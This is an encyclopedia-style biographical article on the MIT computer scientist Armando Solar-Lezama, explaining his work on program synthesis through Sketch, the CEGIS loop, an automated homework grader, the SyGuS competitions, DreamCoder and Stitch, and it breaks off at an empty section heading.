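# Armando Solar-Lezama: career and research in program synthesis

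## Education, posts and honours

Armando Solar-Lezama is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who helped revive program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from descriptions of what they should do. His best-known system is Sketch, a programming language and synthesizer he built for his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, when very few people worked on the problem. He has been on the MIT faculty since 2008, where he holds a chair in the college of computing and leads a research group. Around the end of 2020, he became associate director and chief operating officer of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL).

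Program synthesis has a practical use in automating some of the work of programming. A more surprising use is to build systems that learn by writing programs. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's short profile *Armando Solar-Lezama*, code is a very flexible way to model things, and such systems can be more predictable and robust than those that learn in other ways. Solar-Lezama's career has moved towards this second use, though he has never dropped the first.

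### Program synthesis in one small example

A computer stores a number as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The programmer Nick Fitzgerald poses a puzzle that most people cannot solve on the spot, which is to mark the rightmost 0 in such a row using only three bit manipulations (Fitzgerald (2020), in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*). Given 10100111, the answer should be 00001000, with a single 1 where the input has its rightmost 0.

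Most people can, however, describe a slow way to get it. The procedure starts at the right-hand end, steps left past every 1, and stops at the first 0, where it puts a 1 in that place of the result. If the row has no 0, it returns all zeros. This procedure can serve as a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must do. A specification has to be right, and it helps if a person can see that at a glance, but it need not be fast or clever.

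The quick solution flips every bit of the input x, separately adds 1 to x, and keeps a 1 only where both results have a 1. Programmers write it as ~x & (x + 1). For the input above, flipping gives 01011000 and adding 1 gives 10101000. Both have a 1 only in the fourth place from the right, so this gives the correct result, 00001000. A program synthesizer would take the slow procedure and a list of permitted operations and return this formula, so nobody would have to devise it.

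The number of candidate programs grows quickly with length. If each line can be any of 20 instructions, there are 8,000 three-line programs and about ten trillion ten-line programs. As Fitzgerald points out, trying them all in order of length soon becomes hopeless. Researchers have got further by pruning the search, using better solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true), and sometimes settling for a narrower kind of program.

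The formula worked on one input, which is too little evidence to stop there. Testing every input is impractical, because a row of 64 bits can take about 18 quintillion values, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 500 years. Formal verification instead uses automated reasoning to prove that a program meets its specification on every input considered. Here the proof is short enough to do by hand. Any row x that contains a 0 consists of some left-hand part, then the rightmost 0, then a run of 1s (possibly none). Adding 1 leaves the left-hand part unchanged, turns the 0 into a 1 and turns the run of 1s into 0s. Flipping x changes the 0 and the run in the same way, but also flips every bit in the left-hand part. The left-hand part and its flipped version never have a 1 in the same place, so the two results share a 1 only at the position of the rightmost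 0, and the formula keeps only that 1. If x is all 1s, flipping it gives all 0s, so the formula's result is also all 0s.

Such a proof is only as good as the specification. If the slow procedure had not covered a row of all 1s, a synthesizer could have returned a program that gave any answer for that row, and the program would still have passed verification.

### From Texas A&M to an MIT chair

Solar-Lezama entered Texas A&M University on a nuclear engineering scholarship. The university limited the course load of first-year international students, so he audited extra classes to keep busy. In one of them, Introduction to Algorithms, he did all the homework, took all the exams and earned the highest grade. Until then he had thought of programming as a useful skill, but the course excited him because "you could prove things about algorithms", he told MIT News in *Armando Solar-Lezama*. He changed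 his major to computer science and graduated in three years.

He then applied to three graduate schools. MIT, which had already rejected him as an undergraduate applicant, and Carnegie Mellon both turned him down, but Berkeley accepted him. He arrived intending to continue his work on large parallel computing systems, but he and his advisor, Rastislav Bodik, soon began discussing whether a machine could take over the low-level rearranging of code that such systems require.

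He explained more fully why this appealed to him in CMD-IT's *A Conversation with Tapia 2023 Ken Kennedy Distinguished Speaker* (2023). As an undergraduate he had found artificial intelligence captivating, but its "inherent fuzziness and lack of reliability" bothered him. His experience in high-performance computing had also made programming seem more painful than it had to be. Program synthesis offered automation and a way to tell whether the result worked. He may have tidied up his motives in retrospect, but the account fits what he told MIT News about the algorithms course, where the guarantee also attracted him.

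Solar-Lezama told MIT News that "three or four of us" were pushing program synthesis, and that they met a good deal of hostility for a long time. Other researchers were won over a few at a time, and then rather suddenly there were enough of them to make an active field. He received his doctorate in 2008 with the thesis *Program Synthesis by Sketching*, according to Bodik's list of former students at the University of Washington.

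That same year MIT, which had twice turned him away, hired Solar-Lezama in its Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS), where he started the Computer-Aided Programming Group. He still led the group when his MIT CSAIL profile, *Armando Solar-Lezama*, was last updated in October 2025. The profile describes his aim as reducing the skill and effort needed to write secure, reliable and efficient software.

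MIT granted Solar-Lezama tenure in 2016, when he was an associate professor. MIT MechE's *The Tenured Engineers of 2016* (2016) lists him as one of seven newly tenured members of the School of Engineering. He became a full professor on 1 July 2020, according to the laboratory's annual report for 2019–20, MIT's *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*.

On 1 July 2023, Solar-Lezama became the first Distinguished Professor of Computing in the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. Jae S. Lim, a colleague in his department, funded the chair. According to the college's *Armando Solar-Lezama named inaugural Distinguished Professor of Computing* (2023), he received it as an outstanding member of the faculty with a reputation as a leader and innovator. The college's dean, Daniel Huttenlocher, spoke of his contributions to MIT and to science without singling out any particular result.

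### The post at CSAIL

Solar-Lezama was already helping to run CSAIL, which is large for a university laboratory, when he received the chair. In the 2019–20 academic year it had 1,187 people, counting students and visitors, and about 580 active research awards. Its more than 115 principal investigators (the researchers who lead funded projects) came from 11 MIT departments, and its research volume for the year was about $84.5 million, according to MIT's report *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*. The following year's report, under the same title, lists about 619 awards and more than 124 principal investigators.

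The laboratory's director appoints the associate directors and the chief operating officer. In 2019–20 the director was the roboticist Daniela Rus, whose own duties were strategy, fundraising, laboratory policy and promotion cases. The chief operating officer led operations and initiatives, which left Rus more time to plan. Seven units reported to that officer on all operational matters:

- administrative assistants
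- the CSAIL Alliance Program, which handles relations with industry
- communications
- finance
- human resources
- special projects
- the infrastructure group, which looks after computing and buildings

The job is mostly to keep a large laboratory running, and it carries no authority over what the other professors study. This description dates from the year before Solar-Lezama took over, and the duties may have changed since. CSAIL had just moved into the new college of computing.

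Charles Leiserson, a specialist in parallel computing, preceded Solar-Lezama as chief operating officer. Leiserson held the post in 2019–20 and was also one of two associate directors. A talk listing on *Prof. Armando Solar Lezama*, a page of MIT's Industrial Liaison Program, suggests that Solar-Lezama had both titles by 23 February 2021, the day of the talk. He therefore probably took over between the middle of 2020 and that date. He still had both titles in October 2025, when MIT CSAIL last updated his profile.

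### Honours

His first research honour was an IBM Fellowship, which he won as a doctoral student at Berkeley, according to Bodik's list at the University of Washington. Texas A&M's Department of Computer Science and Engineering later named him a Distinguished Former Student. In 2023 he was the Ken Kennedy Distinguished Lecturer at the Tapia conference in Dallas. The conference promotes diversity in computing and drew more than 2,000 people. He told CMD-IT, one of its organisers, that he planned to encourage students to leave the problems everyone else was working on, citing his own start in program synthesis as an example.

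The research group has also collected paper awards, which MIT CSAIL's *Solar-Lezama wins Robin Milner Young Researcher Award* sets out:

| Year | Conference | Field | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CIDR | database systems | best paper |
| 2013 | SOSP | operating systems | best paper |
| 2020 | ICFP | functional programming | distinguished paper |
| 2021 | HSCC | control of physical systems by computer | best paper |
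| 2023 | EMNLP | natural language processing | outstanding paper |

These awards belong to the group and its co-authors as much as to Solar-Lezama. Only one came from a programming-languages conference, ICFP. The other four came from specialists in other subjects, who had no special reason to care about program synthesis for its own sake. This is decent evidence for MIT CSAIL's claim, in the same article, that the group became well known for applying the technique beyond software development.

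Solar-Lezama received the Robin Milner Young Researcher Award, the honour that most directly reflects his standing among his peers. SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gives the award, which includes a $2,500 prize. Candidates must have begun graduate school or full-time work in computing, whichever came first, no more than 20 years before the nomination deadline. Robin Milner, who died in 2010, designed the programming language ML and built an early practical tool for machine-assisted proof, so the award suits Solar-Lezama, who wants machines to write programs and prove them correct.

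Solar-Lezama received the 2024 Robin Milner Young Researcher Award from ACM SIGPLAN. In its citation, the award committee called program synthesis "an old idea" that he "reignited" with Sketch, and credited Sketch with setting the pattern for later work by using a solver as one stage in producing a program. The committee also credited him with helping to start competitions in which synthesis tools are tested on common benchmark problems, and with finding new uses for synthesis in databases, computer-aided design and machine learning. It praised DreamCoder, a later system from his group that builds up reusable pieces of program as it solves problems, and cited his work on combining programs with machine learning, which it linked to models that are easier to interpret and verify and that generalise better.

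Award citations are written to praise, and "reignited" gives one person a lot of the credit. Solar-Lezama himself recalled three or four people. The list of Milner winners also suggests that the credit should be shared. Ten years earlier the award had gone to Sumit Gulwani, in large part for synthesis from examples. Gulwani's algorithms became the basis of Flash Fill, a feature of Excel 2013 that brought program synthesis to ordinary office workers. ACM SIGPLAN also mentions synthesis in the citations for Eran Yahav in 2020 and Isil Dillig in 2025. The narrower technical claim, that Sketch showed others how to use a solver inside a synthesizer, is easier to credit to Solar-Lezama and his Berkeley collaborators.

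## The Berkeley doctorate and how Sketch works

### StreamBit

Solar-Lezama's first synthesizer at Berkeley, StreamBit, was for writing ciphers, the programs that encrypt data. A cipher's published standard usually describes it bit by bit, but a processor works on 32 or 64 bits at once. To make the cipher fast, a programmer has to rearrange the work so that each instruction operates on a whole word of bits. This is fiddly, and testing can miss the mistakes. *Programming by Sketching for Bit-Streaming Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Rabbah and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a 1996 release of the Blowfish cipher that passed every test case despite a wrong type conversion. The error discarded two thirds of the key in many cases, and an attacker could break three quarters of all keys in under ten minutes.

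Solar-Lezama wrote the paper with his advisor, Bodik, and with Rodric Rabbah of MIT and Kemal Ebcioğlu of IBM. Bodik taught at Berkeley until 2015, when he moved to the University of Washington.

A StreamBit programmer started with a slow, bit-by-bit version of the cipher, which served as the specification. The compiler then improved it with rewrite rules, each of which replaced a small fragment of the program with an equivalent one. Local improvements can miss a good overall plan, so the programmer could supply the plan in a sketch and leave out the details.

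The paper's running example drops every third bit from a stream. The obvious method moves the remaining bits into place a few at a time, and its running time grows in proportion to the word size. A better one shifts some of the bits by one place, then some by two, then some by four, which is enough for a 16-bit word. On a 64-bit Itanium processor, this ran 3.5 times as fast. The sketch for it has one short line per shift and leaves open which bits move at each step. StreamBit determined this from equations about the bits' positions, and rejected the sketch if no choice gave the right result.

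This worked well for an expert. In four hours, one of the authors tried ten designs for a small test cipher and made it run three times as fast as the code the compiler produced unaided. In the paper's user study, four newcomers to StreamBit finished the same cipher, and their programs ran about two and a half times as fast as those of five C programmers. The newcomers wrote no sketches, so the study is evidence for the compiler but provides little evidence about sketching.

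A year later Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, admitted that only one of StreamBit's authors had been able to write non-trivial sketches. A StreamBit sketch was an incomplete rewrite rule. Even a programmer who knew what the finished code should look like often had to split one idea into a series of such rules and keep track of what the compiler would do to the program between them.

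### Programs with holes

Sketch, the system in the 2006 paper, dropped the rewrite rules. Solar-Lezama and Bodik built it with Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, Vijay Saraswat of IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center and Liviu Tancau, another of Bodik's students. The programmer writes a sketch, which is an ordinary program with `??` in place of each missing piece, or hole. The synthesizer replaces each hole with a constant, using a separate, complete program as the specification.

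One of the paper's own examples is the puzzle of marking the rightmost 0, with the slow procedure as the specification. Suppose the programmer remembers that the fast solution adds something to x, flips some bits and combines two results, but has forgotten the constants. The sketch is then

`~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`

and the synthesizer should fill the holes with 0 and 1, which gives the known answer, `~x & (x + 1)`.

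The constants that fill holes are useful beyond arithmetic because they can also determine which piece of code runs. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) used this to swap two values without a temporary variable. The swap combines x and y with the "exclusive or" operation three times, storing each result in x or y, but the order of those assignments is easy to forget. In the sketch, a hole at each step controls the choice between x and y. The synthesizer found the right order (y, x, y) in less than a second and deleted the unused choices from the code.

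To fill the holes, the Sketch compiler first turns both programs into Boolean functions, which are formulas that compute each output bit from the input bits. It can do this because Sketch accepts only programs whose input has a bounded size and which finish within a bounded number of steps, so the compiler can write out every loop in full. Suppose the input has m bits and the holes have k bits between them. The synthesizer then has to settle whether this statement is true:

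∃c ∈ {0,1}ᵏ ∀x ∈ {0,1}ᵐ: P(x) = S(x, c)

Here x is an input and c is a choice of values for all the holes. P(x) is the specification's output on x, and S(x, c) is the sketch's output on x with the holes filled by c. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the statement means that at least one choice of values makes the sketch agree with the specification on every input.

The formula for the lowest bit is the simplest example. If the two holes are a and b, the lowest bit of x + a is 0 exactly when x and a have the same lowest bit, and flipping turns that 0 into a 1. The lowest bit of x + b is 1 exactly when x and b have different lowest bits. The sketch therefore outputs a lowest bit of 1 exactly when the lowest bit of x matches that of a and differs from that of b. The specification requires a 1 exactly when the lowest bit of x is 0, so a must end in 0 and b must end in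 1. Carries from the addition make the formulas for higher bits longer, but the translation works the same way.

### Two solvers in a loop

A SAT solver finds true/false values that make a logical formula true, or shows that there are none. By 2006 such solvers were fast, but they answer only "is there" questions, and the statement above also contains a "for every". Solar-Lezama and his co-authors got round this by having two SAT solvers take turns:

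1. Pick an input at random and put it in a set of test inputs.
2. Have one solver look for hole values that make the sketch agree with the specification on every input in the set. If there are none, stop, because no way of filling the holes can work.
3. Have the other solver look for an input on which the completed sketch and the specification disagree. If there is none, stop, because the program is correct.
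4. Otherwise, add that input to the set and go back to step 2.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 contains a "for every". In step 2 the solver is given the inputs and looks for hole values. In step 3 it is given the hole values and looks for an input. By 2008 Solar-Lezama was calling this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. "Inductive" here means working from particular cases to a general program.

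This invented run shows how the loop might go on the puzzle with four-bit words. Each hole has 16 possible values, so there are 256 pairs. Suppose the first test input is 0 and the first solver proposes 2 and 1.

| Holes | Input x | x + first hole, flipped | x + second hole | Sketch's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0000 | 1101 | 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 2 and 1 | 0001 | 1100 | 0010 | 0000 | 0010 |
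| 0 and 1 | 0000 | 1111 | 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0 and 1 | 0001 | 1110 | 0010 | 0010 | 0010 |

The pair 2 and 1 passes on input 0, but the verifying solver finds that it fails on input 1. With both inputs in the set, the first solver must find a pair that passes on both. It returns 0 and 1. The verifying solver finds no input on which this pair fails, so the loop stops.

Of the 256 pairs, 27 pass on input 0, and nine of those also pass on input 1. The solver's choice among these nine was a little lucky. If it had chosen 4 and 1, which fails on input 3, it would have needed another iteration of the loop. Even so, the inputs 0, 1, 3 and 7 are enough to rule out every pair except 0 and 1.

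Solar-Lezama found that Sketch still solved the puzzle in under a second at 32 bits, where there are about 18 quintillion pairs. He then gave the same sketch a different specification, this time for the rightmost 1, and Sketch returned `~(x - 1) & x`, again in under a second.

The loop is fast when each counterexample rules out a large share of the wrong programs. *Program Synthesis*, Bodik's project page, says an ordinary input usually rules out about 90% of them, and input 0 rules out roughly that share in the small example. In the worst case, though, the loop has to collect every possible input, and Solar-Lezama calls the idea that a few are enough an "empirical hypothesis".

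His evidence for it comes from 30 test problems. On his fitted line, a sketch needed about one extra iteration for every 15 doublings in the number of different programs it could become, and the line accounted for about two thirds of the variation. The worst case was a sketch that adds two four-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table that starts out blank. Each input reveals only one entry of the table, so the loop had to work through essentially all of them.

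Solar-Lezama also compared CEGIS with general-purpose solvers that accept "there is" and "for every" in the same formula. He gave four of his problems to 2clsQ and Quantor, which had won the 2006 and 2008 competitions for such solvers. 2clsQ solved only the easiest, taking 94 seconds when Sketch took a tenth of a second. Quantor roughly matched Sketch on the two easier problems and ran out of memory on the other two. He did not expect CEGIS to beat these solvers on arbitrary formulas, because CEGIS depends on a few inputs being enough.

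### The 2006 evaluation

The main test in the 2006 paper was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that scrambles 128 bits at a time in a series of similar rounds. Fast versions replace most of the work in a round with lookups in four large tables. A programmer would normally have to derive a formula for the entries, using unfamiliar algebra, and then write another program to generate them. In Sketch, the programmer could write `??` for the tables' contents, which left 32,768 unknown bits.

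Each test input settled only a few table entries, so the loop ran for 655 iterations. Solar-Lezama and colleagues report 791 seconds for synthesis and 3,942 seconds for verification, or about 79 minutes in all. The finished cipher performed 50,000 encryptions in 21.3 milliseconds, within 10% of the 19.7 milliseconds taken by the hand-tuned version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The specification took almost 20 seconds. Sketch also proved the finished cipher correct, but the programmer had to know already that tables would work.

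Population count, which means counting the 1s in a word, was a much smaller problem but surprisingly hard. A fast method adds neighbouring bits in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on, using shifts to line the bits up and masks to keep the sums apart. The sketch leaves the shifts, the masks and the number of steps blank. Sketch solved it in 0.1 seconds for 4-bit words and 1.2 seconds for 8-bit words, but needed about 17 minutes for 16-bit words. The 16-bit version had 173 unknown bits, far fewer than AES, but a wrong shift or mask can make the whole answer wrong, whereas the entries in a lookup table are largely independent of one another.

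A hint from the programmer could greatly reduce solving time. In a separate set of runs on 16-bit words, Sketch took 1,594 seconds with everything left blank, but 22 seconds when the programmer specified that the first shift was by one place and that each later shift was a multiple of the one before. Specifying the number of steps helped much less, with a solving time of 319 seconds. It was therefore useful to know which details were hard for the solver, but these are not obvious from reading a sketch.

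Solving time grew less steeply for other problems. Sketch took 99 seconds to synthesize a program that reverses the bits of a 64-bit word. But Solar-Lezama's 2018 course notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, still say that the flexibility of this approach requires significant computation.

### Beyond small, sequential programs

Fixing the input size is no great restriction for ciphers, since the standard fixes it anyway, but it weakens the guarantee for other programs. One of the 2006 examples was Karatsuba's method, which multiplies large numbers using three smaller multiplications instead of the usual four. Sketch completed and verified it for 12-bit numbers but could not prove that it works for numbers of any length, which it does. For most of his later problems with whole numbers, Solar-Lezama verified the programs only on inputs from 0 to 8. They turned out to be correct in general,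 but he could establish that only by examining them himself.

In 2007 the Berkeley and IBM team, joined by Gilad Arnold, found a way past this limit for stencils, which compute each number in a grid from its neighbours, as many scientific simulations do. Even a small grid contains so many bits that it can overwhelm a SAT solver. The team's extension therefore describes one arbitrary entry of the output grid by a formula that still contains the holes, and solves for the holes. As *Program Synthesis* explains, the result is correct for grids of every size. The method depends on the regular structure of stencils, so it does not remove the limit for programs in general.

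The following year, *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) extended CEGIS to programs in which several threads run at once and share data. Such a program can work thousands of times and then fail because two threads took their steps in an unlucky order. A counterexample is therefore a schedule, a list of which thread did what and when. A schedule is less useful than an ordinary input because it may include statements that another candidate program does not contain. The extended system follows each schedule as far as it applies to a given candidate, and rules out the candidate if the failure has occurred by then.

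*The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2009) gives the example of a barrier, which makes every thread wait until all the others have caught up. The sketch lists four things that a thread may need to do on arrival, but leaves blank their order and the conditions for doing them. Sketch filled in the blanks in under three minutes on a laptop. The proof of correctness covered three threads that each passed the barrier three times.

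Solar-Lezama's thesis brought the two lines of work together. His 2009 overview refers readers to it for the full evaluation of Sketch on sequential and concurrent programs, and for details of how the synthesizer learns from a failed schedule. The thesis also covers how the compiler turns a solved sketch into clean code by putting the constants into the holes and removing any code they make unnecessary.

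### Sketch in other people's hands

Sketch was easier to use than StreamBit. Students in a graduate class at Berkeley in the autumn of 2007 wrote nine of the 18 problems that Solar-Lezama later used to measure Sketch's speed. He acknowledged that programmers still forgot to include options that the solution needed, and that when a sketch had no solution, it was hard to find out why because there was no finished program to run and debug.

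At MIT he tried Sketch on undergraduates who had programmed for only one semester. He said in MIT News' *Self-completing programs* (2014) that all of them produced working code, but that in many cases the synthesizer took unacceptably long because of how the students had described the problem. This is the same problem as in the population-count example, and these students had no way of knowing which hint would help. The article gives neither the number of students nor the solving times, so the trial is weak evidence of how often this happened. Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought it unrealistic to expect general use by software developers in the foreseeable future, but saw a place for Sketch in specialised jobs such as speeding up a critical piece of code.

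Solar-Lezama came to much the same view. In a podcast for MIT CSAIL Alliances, recorded after the release of ChatGPT, he said that Sketch had been very influential among researchers but less effective at making code easier to write. Programmers still had to write a good deal of code themselves, and it took skill to judge how much the synthesizer could work out. He had found it "very useful as an internal engine for higher level tools", including several that his group built at MIT. When a tool uses Sketch to solve similar problems repeatedly, someone has to learn only once how to pose them, and the tool's users never have to write a sketch.

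## The MIT group, from synthesis tools to programs that learn

### Homework as a sketch

The Computer-Aided Programming Group had success building Sketch into other tools. MIT News reported in 2014 that CSAIL researchers had used it in a translator from Java to SQL (the usual language for querying databases), an automatic grader for programming homework, and a system that turned hand-drawn diagrams into code.

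In the grader, the student's incorrect program becomes the sketch, and the teacher's solution is the specification. Singh, Gulwani and Solar-Lezama designed it for MIT's introductory programming course and its online version, and described it in *Automated Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Assignments* (2012). Rishabh Singh was a graduate student in the group, and Gulwani worked at Microsoft Research. The online course ran each student's program on a few tests and listed the ones it failed, but beginners struggled to work back from a failed test to the mistake. Some waited hours or days for an answer on the discussion board.

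The instructor gives the tool a correct solution and an error model, which is a list of rules for correcting likely mistakes. One rule might allow a loop to start one place later, and another might allow the program to return `[0]` instead of its current result.

One exercise asked for the derivative of a polynomial, written as a list of coefficients. For 2 − 3x + x² + 4x³ the input is `[2, -3, 1, 4]` and the answer is `[-3, 2, 12]`. One student's program contained three mistakes. It started from the constant term, which put an extra 0 at the front of the answer. It skipped any coefficient equal to 0, so later terms ended up in the wrong places. And for a constant polynomial it returned an empty list instead of `[0]`. The tool deals with such a program as follows:

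1. It finds every place in the program where a rule applies, and puts there a choice between the student's code and the corrections.
2. It translates each choice into holes. Every correction adds 1 to a running total.
3. Sketch runs the CEGIS loop until it finds a version that agrees with the teacher's solution.
4. Sketch then looks for a version with a smaller total, and repeats this until there is none. The last version it found has the fewest corrections.
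5. The tool turns those corrections into messages with line numbers. The instructor decides how much of each correction the student sees.

Three simple rules give 32 versions of this student's program. The fuller error model gives more than ten million, and the tool took about 40 seconds to find that three changes were enough. It compared the two programs on every list of up to four small integers, more than 65,000 inputs in all, while the online course had used ten tests.

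Singh and colleagues tried the tool on 13 sets of submissions, mostly from the two MIT courses. After they removed programs with syntax errors, 12,856 incorrect attempts remained. The tool corrected 8,364 of them, or 65%, in about ten seconds on average. The rate ranged from 31% to 85% across sets. Of the attempts the tool did not correct, some were empty or nearly empty, some used Python features it did not support, and others rested on a misunderstanding that no small correction could fix. Fewer than 1% of attempts ran out of time. In the set with the lowest rate, 260 of the 541 incorrect programs misused a Python function that finds where a value first occurs in a list.

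These figures measure how often the tool found a correction, not whether students learned more from it than from a list of failed tests. Somebody also had to write an error model for each exercise, although a few dozen incorrect solutions were enough to base one on. *Data-Driven Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Exercises*, a 2017 paper, describes SARFGEN, a later tool that didn't need a hand-written error model and could make larger repairs, such as adding or swapping whole statements.

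### Using what a function promises

Larger programs were hard for Sketch because they call other functions. If a program and the square-root routine it called both contained holes, Sketch had to search through the candidate versions of the routine for every candidate version of the program, so the search quickly became too large.

In 2014 Solar-Lezama and four students (Rohit Singh, Rishabh Singh, Zhilei Xu and Rebecca Krosnick) changed Sketch so that the programmer could state the property that the main program relies on. In this example, the property is that the routine's output multiplied by itself equals its input. Sketch checks once that the routine has this property, then uses the property in place of the routine's code. According to MIT News, the new version corrected in milliseconds some homework that the old one had failed to correct. However, the programmer has to work out which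 properties matter. Alur pointed out that people in formal verification had long broken up large proofs in this way, and that the new work brought the idea into synthesis.

### A common format for synthesis problems

Sketch had its own input language, which made it awkward to compare with other synthesizers. Alur, Solar-Lezama and others therefore promoted a standard form of the problem, syntax-guided synthesis. The user supplies a logical formula that the program must satisfy and a grammar that defines which programs the synthesizer may consider. For example, a formula for the larger of two numbers x and y could require that the result is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. If the grammar allows comparisons and "if", a synthesizer can return "if x ≥ y then x, else y". There is no solution if the grammar allows only addition and subtraction.

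Like Sketch's reference program, the formula specifies correct behavior, but it can describe a result without giving a way to compute it. The grammar replaces the sketch. *Language to Specify Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2014) defines the file format, which closely follows SMT-Lib2, an existing language for automated reasoning tools. A file specifies the kind of data involved, the function to find, its grammar and the constraints on it. Any solver that reads the format can attempt the same problem.

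This made competitions possible, and Alur, Dana Fisman of Ben-Gurion University, Rishabh Singh and Solar-Lezama reported on them. The range of problems widened each year. The 2015 competition added tracks for arithmetic with conditions and for loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a program goes round a loop (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2016, *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp'15*). The 2016 competition added a track for synthesis from examples (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2016, *SyGuS-Comp 2016*). By 2017 there were more than 1,500 benchmark problems (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2017, *SyGuS-Comp 2017*).

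Singh had by then left MIT for Microsoft Research. Solar-Lezama told MIT CSAIL Alliances that Singh worked on Flash Fill. *SyGuS-Comp 2018* (Alur, Fisman and colleagues, 2019) lists him at Google Brain.

### DreamCoder

A person chooses the building blocks in all these systems. If the blocks are too basic, even a simple task needs a program too long for any search to find. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis built with Solar-Lezama, the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and others, makes its own building blocks out of programs that have already worked. The system described in *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) starts with a small library of basic functions and 100 to 200 training tasks, each usually given by a few examples. It then repeats a cycle of three phases.

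The first phase, called waking, is an attempt to solve the tasks. A neural network looks at a task's examples and estimates which functions are likely to help, and DreamCoder tries programs in order of estimated probability. It ranks the programs by

P[x | ρ] × P[ρ | L]

where x is the task, ρ a program and L the current library. When the task consists of inputs and outputs, the first factor is 1 if the program reproduces them all and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor is larger for programs that are short when written with the library's functions. So among the programs that work, DreamCoder prefers the shortest, and it keeps the best five for each task.

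In the next step, library learning, DreamCoder looks for new functions that make the library and all the solutions, taken together, as short as possible. Repeated code is often hidden, because two programs can do similar things in different ways. In one example, the first program doubles every number in a list and the second subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder can rewrite them so that they share code that applies some operation to each element. Programmers call this function `map`, and adding it to the library makes both programs much shorter. There were about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. DreamCoder stored them in a compact structure with about a million nodes, which took minutes to compute. Listing them one by one would have taken centuries.

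The third phase, dreaming, trains the neural network. A couple of hundred tasks are too few for this, so DreamCoder makes more by combining library functions at random into programs and using those programs to generate new problems. It solves these by the same search as before, and the network learns to predict the solutions. Half of the network's training comes from these invented problems and half from real tasks that DreamCoder has solved.

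The library and the network help each other, as a hypothetical example shows. With 20 choices at each step, there are about ten trillion ten-step programs, as before. If ten new library functions cut the solution to five steps, there are 30 choices at each step but only about 24 million programs. If the network can then narrow the 30 choices to the five most likely, about 3,000 programs remain.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains: list processing, text editing, drawing, building towers from blocks, describing text patterns, fitting curves, physical laws and basic recursive programming. In list processing, it first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, then used that to find the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program had five function calls. Written using only the original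 functions, it had 32, and they estimate that brute-force search would have needed more than 10⁷² years to find that version.

The text-editing test used 108 problems from the 2017 synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards. With the competition's allowance of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the 82.4% solved by CVC4, the competition's best entry. The comparison slightly favors CVC4, because the competition provided a hand-made set of functions for each problem, while DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them. In drawing and tower building, DreamCoder solved nearly every test task. No alternative, including versions without library learning or without the neural network, solved more than 60%.

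For physics, DreamCoder started with arithmetic and a few operations on lists. From these it built operations on vectors and a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force. After eight cycles it had found 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. The researchers had generated the data from the known equations, so unlike a scientist making a discovery, DreamCoder did not have to decide what to measure. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that most real data is far messier than the problems they chose.

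Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The experiment that used the most computing began with little more than the basic operations of the 1959 language Lisp. DreamCoder solved all 20 beginners' programming tasks and reinvented a standard set of list functions, but this took about five days on 64 processors, or roughly a year of processor time. The researchers concluded that learning everything from scratch was unlikely to be the best route. They modelled the division of work on sketching, with people supplying useful general building blocks and the system learning the specialised ones.

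### Faster library learning

Rewriting every program to expose common code takes a great deal of computation as programs grow. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, a tool that skips the rewriting and constructs the common function directly. The team again included Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, as well as Ellis, who had moved to Cornell University.

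Their own example has three short programs, which contain these expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

The best function to extract is 3 + a × b, which fits once in each expression. Stitch starts with a blank and fills it in step by step, using `??` for the unfinished parts much as Sketch does. The partial function 3 + ?? fits in four places, because it also fits the 3 + x inside the second expression. Filling in the multiplication leaves three. Adding detail can never increase the number of places, so Stitch can discard most of the search early.

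A function's value is roughly its size multiplied by the number of places where it fits. The function 3 + a × b has three fixed symbols and fits in three places, so it scores 9. Functions that begin 2 + ?? can fit only 2 + 4 and 2 + 1, which have six symbols between them, so none of these functions can save more than six symbols. Once Stitch has found the function that scores 9, it can skip them all.

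Bowers and colleagues found that, on DreamCoder's own library-learning tasks, Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries of similar or better quality. Stitch also processed collections of a few hundred longer programs in seconds or minutes, while DreamCoder's method could not handle even the simplest of these collections.

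Stitch gains speed by comparing programs as written, so it can miss code that does the same thing in a different form, such as x + 1 and 1 + x, an example from *AbstractBeam* (2024). Bowers and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary and show how to run Stitch on top of a store of rewritten programs.

### Neurosymbolic programming

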